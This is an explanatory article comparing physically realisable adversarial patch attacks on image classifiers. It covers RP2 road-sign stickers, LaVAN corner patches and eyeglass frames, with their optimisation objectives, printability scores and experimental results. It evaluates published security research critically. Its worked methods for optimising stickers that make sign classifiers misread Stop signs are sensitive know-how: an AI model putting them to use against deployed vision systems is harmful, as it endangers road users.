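# Physically realisable adversarial patch attacks on image classifiers: LaVAN, RP2 and GDPA compared

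## What an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers a small part of an image and causes an image classifier to mislabel the whole image. It is a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model errs where a person would not. Most early research on adversarial examples studied changes too faint to see. An attacker could in principle print a patch and stick it to an object, so researchers have worried about stickers on road signs and patterned glasses worn in front of face-recognition cameras. However, many of the success rates they report come from patches inserted into image files with software, and these patches may not work when printed.

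### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Inception v3, a network attacked in several of the experiments below, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) per pixel. Each image therefore has 268,203 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic, using weights fixed during training, and outputs one score for each class. This score, called a logit, can be any real number.

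A last step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a classifier with three classes outputs a logit of 4 for "stop sign", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield", the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Their sum is 64.7, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

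Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen class. In the example it is 0.17 for "stop sign" and 2.17 for "speed limit". The computer works out the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved a little. It then shifts the weights to reduce the loss for the correct class.

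An attacker can use the same method but keep the weights fixed and change the image. The gradient with respect to the pixels shows which way to adjust each colour value. To make the classifier label the stop sign "speed limit", the attacker takes the cross-entropy for "speed limit" as the loss, computes its gradient g at the image x, replaces x with x − αg for a small step size α, and clips the values to the valid range. Repeating these steps enough times changes the label.

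### Faint noise and visible patches

In the classic version of the attack, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. This works well when the attacker can give the classifier a digital file, but badly when the image has to be printed first. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network in every digital attempt with changes that averaged 1.7 per pixel across the face. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error per pixel was 22.9, about thirteen times the average change that the attack needed to preserve.

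A patch attack strikes a different bargain. The attacker gives up most of the image and in return may do anything at all inside a small region. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, write the operation as

x′ = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙δ

Here x is the original image, δ is the pattern, and m is the mask, an array with 1 at every pixel the patch may change and 0 elsewhere. The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. (One line of the paper's running text prints a minus before the second term; the paper's numbered equation and its algorithm both have the plus.)

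For example, let an image of four grey pixels be x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4), with mask m = (0, 0, 1, 1) and patch δ = (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.9). Then (1 − m)⊙x = (0.2, 0.5, 0, 0) and m⊙δ = (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9), so x′ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9). The first two pixels keep their values and the last two take the patch's. The two 0.7s in δ have no effect because the mask is 0 there. Faint noise with ε = 0.02 might instead give (0.22, 0.48, 0.82, 0.38), which changes every pixel by only 0.02.

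Replacement also models an opaque sticker better than addition does. If the attacker added the masked pattern to the image, the last two pixels would become 0.9 and 1.3. The second is brighter than white, and both depend on the pixels underneath. Some attacks still add noise within a mask. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses x + (N⊙M), with noise N and mask M, because the goal is a local change that people will not notice.

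### What the attacker wants and knows

The source class is the clean image's label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the attacked image gets any other label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gets one particular label, the target class. For face recognition, Sharif and colleagues call these "dodging" (avoiding recognition) and "impersonation" (passing for a particular person). The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds, though papers differ on which images they count. Targeted and untargeted rates are never directly comparable.

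In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the weights of the victim model and can compute the exact gradient. In the black-box setting, where the weights are unknown, the attacker can optimise the patch on a surrogate model, a network the attacker can inspect, and hope that it also fools the victim. The attacker can also query the victim and use its outputs to adjust the patch. Sharif and colleagues did this to Face++, a commercial face-recognition service that returned only the three most likely names with confidence scores. All four of their digital impersonations with coloured eyeglass frames succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair of faces. The team did not try to print those frames.

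An image-specific patch only has to work on one picture, while a universal patch has to work on many, including pictures the attacker has never seen. Universal patches need to cover more of the image. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which changing one pixel of a 32-by-32 image, 0.1% of the picture, was enough for an untargeted, image-specific, white-box attack to succeed on most images. The paper's own patches, which were universal and targeted, had to be far larger.

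### Eyeglasses, a turtle and a toaster

The printed patch originated in the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. The frames covered about 6.5% of a 224-by-224 face image, and the team optimised only their colours. A perturbation fitted to one photograph would fail when the wearer moved, so they optimised a single pattern across a set of photographs of the wearer, shifting the frames by up to three pixels and rotating them by up to four degrees. They also added two penalties to the loss. One discouraged abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly. The other, the non-printability score (NPS), increases as the pattern's colours move away from those a printer can produce.

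In digital tests on two networks that the team had trained to recognise its own members, both dodging and impersonation succeeded every time. Three of the researchers then wore printed frames in front of a camera. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of the photographs, although one of the three needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to fool one of the networks. The success rate for impersonation ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the room had no exterior windows and the wearers kept a fixed distance from the camera and a neutral expression.

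Small shifts of a pair of glasses are a long way from the range of views that a camera may have of an object. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, supplied the general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker first chooses a distribution T of changes that the picture might undergo on its way to the classifier, such as rotation, rescaling, shifts in brightness and camera noise. The attacker then looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

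E<sub>t∼T</sub> [ log P(target class | t(x′)) ]

that is, the average log-probability of the target class over random changes t drawn from T, while keeping x′ close to the original in appearance. Nobody can compute this average exactly. At each step the computer draws a fresh batch of random changes, applies them, and averages the gradients that come back through them.

Athalye and colleagues showed what EOT can do by altering whole images and whole surfaces, not by adding patches. In simulation, the classifier gave the target label under an average of 96.4% of random changes across 1,000 flat images, and 83.4% for three-dimensional objects. The team also 3D-printed two objects, a small sample, and took 100 photographs of each. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. The team acknowledges that EOT does not guarantee success for views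 outside the chosen distribution, and that a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation.

Brown and colleagues carried EOT over to patches. They dropped the requirement that the result resemble the original and averaged over two more things, the background image x and the position l:

p̂ = arg max<sub>p</sub> E<sub>x∼X, t∼T, l∼L</sub> [ log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A transforms the patch p by t and pastes it onto x at l. The workshop version of *Adversarial Patch* expresses this with a mask m, as t(m⊙z) + t(1 − m)⊙x for a patch z. This is the replacement formula with a random rotation, scaling and shift applied to the patch and its mask. Because the optimisation never repeats a background in the same arrangement, the resulting pattern depends little on the scene.

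The team made patches for the class "toaster" and tested them on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They optimised and tested one kind of patch on a single network, and another on all five together. For the black-box test, they optimised the patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. In all these tests, software pasted the patch digitally at random positions into 400 test images for each patch size. The accompanying notebook, *Code from Adversarial Patch*, tests sizes from 1% to 50% of the image and rotates the patch by up to 22.5 degrees either way. The paper plots success against patch size but gives no table. Karmon and colleagues read the plots as showing that a white-box patch has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases, and a patch disguised with a tie-dye pattern about 35%. An ordinary picture of a toaster,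 used as the control, did much worse than the optimised patches.

The physical evidence is more limited. Placing a printed sticker beside a banana on a table changed VGG16's classification from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. However, VGG16 was among the networks Brown and colleagues had used to optimise the patch, and the paper gives no success rate over a set of photographs. They saw some effect in a phone application whose model they had not used for optimisation, but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the view.

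### Four meanings of "transfer"

"Transfer" can mean at least four things in research on adversarial patches. A patch may still work on other images, at other positions within an image, on other models, or after it is printed. A patch that transfers in one of these senses may not transfer in the others.

A patch that works across images often works across positions too. When Karmon and colleagues optimised a patch for one image at one position, moving it by a single pixel restored the original label, and the patch also failed in another image. They fixed both problems by drawing a random image and a random position at each step of the optimisation. They call the resulting patches "transferable", which is accurate for images and positions, but they also state that the patches remain specific to the model used to make them.

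Cross-model transfer is a patch's success on a different model from the one it was trained on, and a black-box attacker with a surrogate depends on it. The held-out fifth network in the toaster experiment tests this. Printing a patch poses a separate problem, since paper, ink, light and lens can alter the pattern even when the model stays the same. Sharif and colleagues' impersonation attacks always succeeded in digital files, but on the same networks their success rate fell as low as 16% in front of a camera. Brown and colleagues changed both the model and the medium in their phone test, so its weak result cannot be attributed to either change alone. They suggest that the lack of a printability term may partly explain it.

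### What "physically realisable" requires

Sharif and colleagues call an attack physically realisable when the attacker changes what is in front of the camera rather than the digital image. For a patch, this means meeting three requirements. The pattern must stay within a bounded region that the attacker can reach, such as the surface of a sign but not the sky behind it. Its colours must be printable, with some allowance for the printer's errors. Its effect must also survive changes in distance, angle and light. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) adds that the camera must be able to register the change, which rules out very faint noise but is seldom a problem for a visible patch.

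Any attack with a small mask meets the first requirement on paper, but the others take further work and then a test. Some of Karmon and colleagues' patches contain values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no printer or screen can show, and they state that they did not attempt a physical attack. Other papers use "physically realizable" more loosely. *Jujutsu* (2021), a paper on defending classifiers against patches, uses it for any patch made robust with EOT, which describes how somebody made the patch and leaves open whether anyone photographed it. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) evaluates "physically realizable" attacks only in digital form. It acknowledges that printing and sampling errors would probably weaken the attacks, so its figures for the defended models are a lower bound. It seems fair to read a digital result this way, as a rough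 upper limit on how well the same pattern would work in print.

Eykholt and colleagues developed Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which optimises stickers for a particular road sign. They tested the printed stickers with a camera, both standing still and from a moving car. LaVAN ("localized and visible adversarial noise") places a patch covering about 2% of the image away from the main object, and was applied only to digital images. Li and Ji's (2021) Generative Dynamic Patch Attack (GDPA) trains a second network to produce both the pattern and its position for each image. Li and Ji did not test printed patches either.

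## RP2: stickers designed for a physical road sign

The main test case for Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) is the American Stop sign, with a speed limit sign as the target class. A road sign is in some ways hard to attack because its plain surface leaves little detail to hide a pattern in, and a camera on an approaching car captures it at constantly changing distances and angles, under uncontrolled lighting.

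The work has two main versions. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) presented the method and the road-sign experiments. The final version, by Eykholt and colleagues, adds tests on two household objects and a function in the mathematics. Both versions assume a white-box attacker who can alter the sign but not the camera's image, since anyone able to edit the image could feed the classifier a different picture. The team left physical black-box attacks as an open question.

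### From one photograph to many

RP2 starts from the ordinary problem of changing a single image. Let x be a photograph of the sign, f the classifier, y* the target class and J the loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

arg min<sub>δ</sub> λ‖δ‖<sub>p</sub> + J(f(x + δ), y*)

For an untargeted attack, the attacker subtracts the loss for the true class instead, which drives that class's probability down.

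The norm ‖δ‖<sub>p</sub> measures the perturbation's size. The L1 norm (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the L2 norm (p = 2) is the square root of the sum of their squares. The constant λ sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. Suppose a faint perturbation has norm 0.5 and leaves a loss of 1.2, while a stronger one has norm 2 and reduces the loss to 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the total is 1.25 for the faint perturbation and 0.5 for the stronger one, so minimising the total favours the stronger one. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.7 and 2.3, so the faint one is favoured instead.

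Like the eyeglass frames, the pattern has to work in more than one photograph. The team therefore photographed the sign at different distances and angles and in different light, and replaced the single loss with an average over all k photographs:

arg min<sub>δ</sub> λ‖δ‖<sub>p</sub> + (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> J(f(x<sub>i</sub> + δ), y*)

The RP2 paper optimised a single perturbation, δ, over 34 photographs, none of them from the datasets used to train and test the classifiers. Because cross-entropy is logarithmic, failing badly on any one photograph produces a large loss. If a perturbation gives the target class a probability of 0.9 in one photograph and 0.01 in another, the losses are 0.11 and 4.61, with an average of 2.36. A perturbation that reaches only 0.5 in both has an average loss of 0.69, so minimising the average loss favours it.

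This average closely resembles EOT, but EOT generates its random changes in software, whereas RP2 uses real photographs. These already contain lens and lighting effects that a simulation may leave out, and the final version of RP2 adds synthetic changes to them. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, built a similar attack using only random software changes, and they describe it as closer to EOT for that reason.

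### Keeping the pattern on the sign

So far nothing confines δ to the sign. RP2 adds a mask m for this, so that the optimiser works only with m⊙δ.

RP2 adds the masked perturbation to the photograph, whereas Karmon and colleagues' formula replaces the pixels underneath. For strong perturbations, the two methods give nearly the same result once the computer clips the values to the valid range. For example, adding (0.5, 0.95, 0.95) to a red pixel of the sign with the value (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) gives (1.2, 1.05, 1.05), which clips to white. Subtracting (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) from the same pixel takes all three values below zero, which clips to black. The best stickers against one of the classifiers were solid black and white rectangles. Evtimov and colleagues attribute this to the small area of the stickers, where only very large changes were enough.

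Another problem is that the sign's position varies between photographs taken from different viewpoints. In the 2017 version, the team cropped and rescaled the photographs before the optimisation, which roughly aligned the signs. The final version instead includes an alignment function T<sub>i</sub> in the objective, which transforms the perturbation in the same way as the sign in photograph i. If the sign appears rotated, T<sub>i</sub> rotates the perturbation by the same amount.

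For example, if the sign fills pixels 2 to 5 in a row of six, a perturbation that darkens only pixel 3 changes the sign's second pixel. In another photograph, where the sign fills pixels 3 to 6, T<sub>i</sub> moves the perturbation to pixel 4 so that it still darkens the sign's second pixel. Without T<sub>i</sub>, the perturbation would stay at pixel 3 and darken the edge of the sign, whereas a real sticker stays in the same place on the sign when the camera moves.

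### Colours that a printer can produce

The last part of the objective is the non-printability score that Sharif and colleagues introduced for their eyeglass frames. It needs a set P of colours that a printer can produce. For each colour p̂ in the pattern, the attacker multiplies together its distances to all the colours in P, and then adds up these products over the whole pattern:

NPS(δ) = Σ<sub>p̂∈δ</sub> Π<sub>p′∈P</sub> |p̂ − p′|

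Suppose the printer has only two colours, a dark grey (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and a light grey (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), and the pattern contains one dark red, (0.5, 0.1, 0.1). The red differs from the dark grey only in its first value, so their distance is 0.4. Its distance to the light grey is √(0.4² + 0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.2. The score is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48.

If the optimiser shifts the red until it equals either the dark grey or the light grey, one distance becomes 0, so the product is 0 however far away the other grey is. The formula multiplies the distances because a sum would still give a printable dark grey a penalty of 1.39 for its distance from the light grey, and would pull every colour towards the middle of the palette.

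The product also has a weakness: its size depends on the number of colours in the palette. If a colour is at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours, its penalty is 0.5³⁰, about one billionth, which is negligible beside the other terms. On a colour scale from 0 to 255, the same product would be extremely large. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) avoids this by using only the squared distance from each colour to its nearest printable colour. If that distance is 0.4, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16, and adding more distant colours to the palette would not change it.

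Both forms of the score are only as accurate as the palette they use. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) objects that attackers compute the score against a fixed reference set instead of measuring the printer they actually use. RP2's experiments partly support this objection, since the team found that the camera did not record their printed white as full white. RP2's published equation also scores only the perturbation, although the printer has to reproduce the sticker's final colour, which is the sign's colour plus the perturbation. This probably made little difference for plain black and white stickers.

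With all the parts in place, the final objective is

arg min<sub>δ</sub> λ‖m⊙δ‖<sub>p</sub> + NPS + E<sub>x<sub>i</sub>∼X<sup>V</sup></sub> J(f(x<sub>i</sub> + T<sub>i</sub>(m⊙δ)), y*)

where X<sup>V</sup> stands for the varied images of the sign, both photographed and synthetic. The team minimised the 2017 version with Adam, a standard gradient method.

### Where the stickers go

The objective takes the mask as given, so the team had to choose one. They began with a mask that covered the entire sign, an octagon for the Stop sign. This produces a full-size poster that looks like a faded sign and is laid over the real one. Strictly speaking, the poster is not a patch, because it changes the whole object. They then tried graffiti stickers that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE". These did less well, and the team suspected that the letters lay on parts of the sign that had little influence on the label.

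To find the influential parts, they ran the optimisation over the whole sign again, this time with the L1 norm as the penalty. Compare a perturbation that changes one pixel by 0.6 with another that changes four pixels by 0.3 each. Both have an L2 norm of 0.6, so an L2 penalty treats them alike. Their L1 norms are 0.6 and 1.2, so an L1 penalty makes the spread-out version twice as expensive. L1 also presses on a small value as hard as on a large one, and pixels that contribute little to the attack therefore tend to go all the way to zero. (Evtimov and colleagues describe the L1 penalty as a charge on the number of altered pixels. That is strictly the L0 norm, though L1 has a similar effect in practice.)

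This run left a handful of small regions. The team covered them with rectangles, used these as the new mask, and optimised the perturbation again inside it with an L2 penalty. They chose rectangles because the result would look like abstract art.

A person then draws the stickers by hand, using the L1 result as a map. *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition* (2020) notes that the learned mask does not resemble stickers until someone edits it. This manual step also makes the method hard to repeat on other signs. The code for finding the positions is not public, so *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* had to reuse the positions the RP2 team had published for the Stop sign. Pavlitska and colleagues automated the step by keeping every pixel where the L1 perturbation exceeded a fixed threshold. They also name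 an L2 penalty for the second run, but their listed settings give it a weight of zero, which suggests that it matters little once the mask is small. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) drops the sign-specific search and puts its stickers at the same spot on every sign.

### Two classifiers and two kinds of test

The team trained both road-sign classifiers they attacked. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a final layer that scores 17 types of American sign. They trained it on 4,083 images from the LISA dataset, and it labelled 91% of the test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN is a larger network for the 43 classes of a German dataset. The team had no German Stop signs to experiment on, so they replaced those in the data with American ones. GTSRB-CNN's accuracy was 95.7%.

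Both networks take 32-by-32-pixel images. A 30-inch Stop sign that fills such an image has about one pixel per inch, so a sticker a few inches wide is a few pixels wide.

In the lab test, a stationary camera photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle. The team used five angles at 5 feet, from head-on to 60 degrees, three at 10 feet, up to 30 degrees, and two each at 15 and 20 feet, up to 15 degrees. At 25, 30 and 40 feet they photographed the sign only head-on. Seven of the 15 views were therefore head-on, and all the steep angles were at close range.

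For the drive-by test, the team fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed the approach from about 250 feet away until the car passed the sign, at speeds of up to 20 mph. The track was straight and ran through a mostly empty parking lot, where a team member held the sign. They took every tenth frame from two such videos, and taking every fifteenth made no significant difference. In both tests they cropped each image to the sign, shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels and gave it to the classifier, whose output was not used to control a car.

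The success rate counts only those views in which the classifier labels the clean sign correctly:

success rate = (views with the clean sign correct and the altered sign labelled y*) ÷ (views with the clean sign correct)

Suppose the classifier misreads the clean sign in 3 of 15 views, and the altered sign receives the target label in 9 of the other 12 and in 2 of those 3. The success rate is 9/12, or 75%. The 2 extra hits are excluded because otherwise the rate could include views that the classifier would have misread anyway. Drive-by frames can only be paired loosely with clean ones, because two drives never produce the same pictures. This hardly mattered, since LISA-CNN read the clean Stop sign correctly in all the lab views, with an average confidence of 96.8%, and in all the sampled video frames.

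### How the printed signs fared

All the results in this table come from printed patterns in front of a camera, and all are targeted.

| Printed pattern | Classifier | Source → target | Lab views | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | Stop → Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Stop → Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | none reported |
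| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Stop → Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Stop → Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Poster altering only the arrow | LISA-CNN | Right Turn → Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | none reported |

The poster was the strongest attack. The team attributes this to the number of pixels it changes, since more of the pattern survives when the image shrinks or the camera moves to one side. They also printed an unaltered sign as a control. The classifier labelled it correctly every time, so printing alone did not cause the errors.

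For the Right Turn sign, the RP2 attack changed only the arrow and used a higher λ to keep the changes faint. The classifier still mislabelled the sign in all 15 views. It gave the target label, "Stop", in 11 of them, but never with more than 52% confidence.

The graffiti failed mostly at close range. Four of its five failures came at 5 feet and the other at 10 feet and 30 degrees, while it succeeded in all seven views from 15 feet or more. The abstract stickers also failed near the sign. In the drive-by videos, the failures on both classifiers came within about 5 feet. The attacks were optimised for greater distances and, as with EOT, weakened outside the conditions they were optimised for. Evtimov and colleagues argue that these failures do not make the attack less serious, because a car 5 feet from a Stop sign can no longer react. That is reasonable if the system has already acted on the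 wrong label, but they tested no such system.

The abstract stickers succeeded against LISA-CNN in every lab view, but the margin was narrow at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the classifier gave the target class, "Speed Limit 45", 37% confidence and "Stop" 31%. Average confidence in the target was 62.4% for the stickers and 80.5% for the poster.

On GTSRB-CNN the confidences were higher and the failures more abrupt. At 20 feet and 15 degrees, the network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 80" with 97% confidence. Five feet closer, at the same angle, it predicted "Stop" with 90% confidence. The attack succeeded in all seven head-on views, and its three failures were all at an angle. Because the prediction can change this much between neighbouring settings, 15 settings are too few to show what happens between them.

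### A microwave and a mug

The final version of the paper also reports tests on household objects. These used Inception v3, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet and which takes much larger images than the team's own classifiers. A printed sticker on a microwave produced the target label, "phone", in 90% of the photographs. A sticker on a coffee mug produced "cash machine" in 71.4%, and the failures came at the longer distances.

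The road-sign stickers had failed close up. The difference is probably because a mug is small, so a sticker on it soon covers very few pixels as the camera moves away. These two results are the best evidence that RP2 does not depend on quirks of the two small-image road-sign networks. However, they cover only two objects, and neither was tested from a moving vehicle.

### How much weight the figures can bear

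The tests used few views of the sign. If the 15 lab photographs were independent samples of everything a camera might see, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The photographs are less informative than that because they show the same sign at settings the team chose in advance. The video frames are not independent either, since frames from one video resemble each other. Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the lighting and that nothing blocked the camera's view of the sign.

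The comparison between graffiti and abstract stickers is the main evidence that the L1 search finds the right places, but it is weaker than the gap between 66.67% and 100% suggests, because the two sets of stickers differed in shape as well as position. The team also changed the size and material of the printed stickers by hand, after seeing that small white areas blended into their surroundings when the computer shrank the image. The reported rates therefore measure RP2 together with this manual tuning. The control for the stickers was a bare sign. Signs with arbitrary black and white rectangles would have shown how much of the effect comes from the optimisation, although such rectangles seem very unlikely to have produced the same chosen label in all 15 views.

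When Pavlitska and colleagues trained eight network designs on the same kinds of data and attacked them digitally, LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool, and general-purpose designs were much less vulnerable. Size alone does not explain this, because LISA-CNN has about 0.7 million weights but their version of GTSRB-CNN has 16.6 million, more than any of the general-purpose networks they tried. Their LISA-CNN also reached 99.7% accuracy on a slightly different selection of signs, compared with 91% for the original. The RP2 team may have attacked an unusually weak model, so the attack's success in 84.8% of drive-by frames is a poor guide to road-sign classifiers in general.

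Neat crops also helped the attack. In the main tests, a person cropped the sign out of each image. A car's software has to find the sign in the whole scene, and the box it draws may be off-centre or too loose. When Eykholt and colleagues used pseudo-random crops instead, targeted success averaged 70% and 60% in the two sets of tests they report. The stickers therefore still work when the cropping is somewhat imprecise, but less often. These experiments do not show whether a detector would find the altered sign at all.

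The team calls both posters and stickers inconspicuous, arguing that people are used to faded and vandalised signs. They did not test this with human observers and leave that to later work.

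## LaVAN: a small visible patch away from the object

RP2's stickers lie on the sign itself, and the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues surround the eyes. Karmon and colleagues think both placements help the attacker. The area around the eyes is very important in face recognition, and many traffic signs are little more than coloured rectangles on a plain background, so it is not very surprising that extra rectangles confuse a sign classifier. LaVAN gives up this advantage by placing a 42-by-42-pixel square near a corner of a 299-by-299 image, leaving the main object in view. The square covers just under 2% of the image. Karmon and colleagues test whether so small a patch can make Inception v3 output any label the attacker chooses.

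The team cared more about the blind spots of image classifiers than about security, and all their tests were white-box and digital.

### Raising one logit and lowering another

The altered image is again x′ = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙δ. Let M(y | x′) be the logit that the network gives to class y. LaVAN looks for the pattern δ that solves

arg max<sub>δ</sub> [ M(y<sub>target</sub> | x′) − M(y<sub>source</sub> | x′) ]

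Maximising this difference raises the target's logit and lowers the source's. Karmon and colleagues use logits instead of probabilities because this decouples the classes and speeds up the optimisation.

Brown and colleagues train the toaster patch to maximise the logarithm of p, the target's probability. The gradient weights the target's logit by 1 − p and every other logit by minus that class's probability. At the start, when the source has a probability of 99% and the target almost zero, the weights are about 1 for the target and −0.99 for the source. LaVAN's weights are 1 and −1, so the two methods begin in nearly the same direction.

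Later, once the target has 88% probability and the source 12%, the log-probability weights have shrunk to 0.12 and −0.12, while LaVAN's are still 1 and −1. LaVAN's constant weights suit an attacker who wants high confidence as well as the target label. But its formula has no term for any other class. If the target's logit is 7, the source's is 3 and a third class has 8, the difference is 4 in the target's favour, but the classifier outputs the third class.

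### Errors in the printed algorithm

The procedure starts with a patch of zeros. Each round inserts the patch, calculates the logits and their gradients, and changes the patch by a small step of size ε. The procedure stops when the target's probability reaches a chosen threshold, 90% in the experiments. However, the printed algorithm departs from the equation in several places, so coding it literally would not produce a working attack.

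One error is the sign of the update. The algorithm subtracts the gradient of the target's logit and adds the gradient of the source's, which reduces the target's logit relative to the source's when the attack needs to increase it. Suppose the patch is a single value v = 0.5, the target's logit is 2v and the source's is −v. The target's logit minus the source's is 3v = 1.5, and the gradient of this difference is 3. With ε = 0.1, the printed step moves v to 0.2 and the difference falls to 0.6. Adding instead of subtracting moves v to 0.8 and the difference rises to 2.4. The minus sign would be right for a loss the attacker wants to minimise, so it may be left over from an earlier formulation.

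The algorithm also replaces the source class with whichever class currently has the highest score. This can help early on, because it pushes down a third class when that class scores highest. But once the target has the highest score, the two gradients are identical and cancel, so the patch stops changing. For example, if only two classes have non-negligible probability, with logits of 7 for the target and 5 for the source, the update as printed would leave the target's probability at 88%, just short of the threshold.

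Finally, the algorithm takes the gradient with respect to x, the clean image. The clean pixels under the patch have no effect on x′, because the mask removes them, so that gradient is zero exactly where the patch needs it. The intended gradient must be the one with respect to the altered image. With all three corrections, the update is

δ ← δ + ε m⊙∇<sub>x′</sub> [ M(y<sub>target</sub> | x′) − M(y<sub>source</sub> | x′) ]

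The algorithm as printed could hardly have produced the reported results, so the mistakes are probably in the write-up rather than the code. Later papers follow the equation. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines the second term as the logit of the class predicted for the clean image, and that class stays fixed throughout. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) likewise describes each step as moving away from the source class and towards the target.

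### Values that no image can contain

The equation places no limit on the values in δ, so Karmon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of patch. They let a network-domain patch contain any values, including ones outside the valid pixel range, but clip the values of an image-domain patch to that range. If an update raises a pixel from 0.95 to 1.15, the network-domain patch keeps 1.15, while clipping reduces the value to 1 in the image-domain patch.

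Extreme values give the attacker more influence per pixel. The first layer of a network multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds up the results. A pixel with a weight of 0.5 contributes at most 0.5 to that sum if its value cannot exceed 1, but it contributes 3 if its value is 6. This extra influence can make up for the small size of a patch that covers 2% of the image.

A network-domain attack requires more access than an image-domain one. An ordinary image file cannot store a pixel brighter than white, so the attacker must alter the array of numbers after the software has read the file and before the network receives it. Someone who can only upload pictures is limited to image-domain patches. The paper's algorithm has no clipping step, so it is the network-domain version.

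### One image, one position

For the first experiment, the team drew 100 random combinations of an image, a target class and a position near a corner, and optimised a separate patch for each, for up to 10,000 epochs. The network output a label other than the source class in 98% of cases. The target was the top class in 91%, and it reached at least 90% confidence in 79%.

The paper's counts are inconsistent. It describes 100 combinations, then gives the 79% as a share of 110, and later reports 75 high-confidence successes out of 100. These discrepancies do not affect the conclusion, because with about 100 trials, a measured rate of 79% is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 86%, and the conflicting figures all lie in that range.

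Naseer and colleagues ran the single-image attack on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They placed each 42-by-42 patch at random along the border of the image and allowed up to 1,000 iterations. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 75.61% to 11.00%. Assuming the patches did not correct any wrong labels, they made the model misclassify about 85% of the images it had classified correctly. That is less than the 98% in the original experiment, perhaps because the runs were shorter, but it confirms that the original result was not due to a lucky sample of 100.

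In both experiments, each team placed patches at the edges of the image because an object is least likely to be there. A large object can still reach a corner, so some patches may have covered part of the object.

Naseer and colleagues also found the attack highly sensitive to position, which is consistent with its failure after a one-pixel shift. When Karmon and colleagues moved a patch to another image, it worked only if they also moved a border of the original picture, about 25% of the pixels on each side. The optimiser had evidently fitted the patch to its surroundings as well as to the network.

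### One patch for many images

Karmon and colleagues trained the universal patches on a set of 100 images. Each step drew a random image and position, then adjusted the patch towards the shared target class and away from that image's source class. The procedure resembles the one for the toaster patch, but uses a different loss and no random rotation or scaling. Training stopped once the target class had reached 90% confidence in 30 consecutive draws.

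LaVAN then tested each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 images not used for training. The network-domain patches made the target the top class in 89% of cases and removed the source label in every case, although the target reached 90% confidence in only 43%. With image-domain patches, the target came first in 74.1% of cases. This last figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can only supply a picture, and it is still very high for a patch of this size, given 1,000 possible classes.

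The corner was a difficult position for the patch. The team also moved the patches across the test images, placing them at every second pixel, for about 16,600 positions per image. In one example, a "volcano" patch on a picture of a gondola reduced the probability of "gondola" to nearly zero almost everywhere. Averaged over all targets and images, the target label reached 90% confidence at a little over 80% of the positions, and the source label disappeared at 98% of them.

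The sweep used the same test images, so unfamiliar images cannot explain the 43% in the corner, and position must account for most of the gap. One likely reason is that fewer of the network's filters overlap a pixel at the edge, so a patch there has fewer ways to affect the output. Many positions in the sweep are near the middle, where the patch may cover part of the object. The 43% and 89% are therefore better evidence than the sweep that a patch can work without touching the object.

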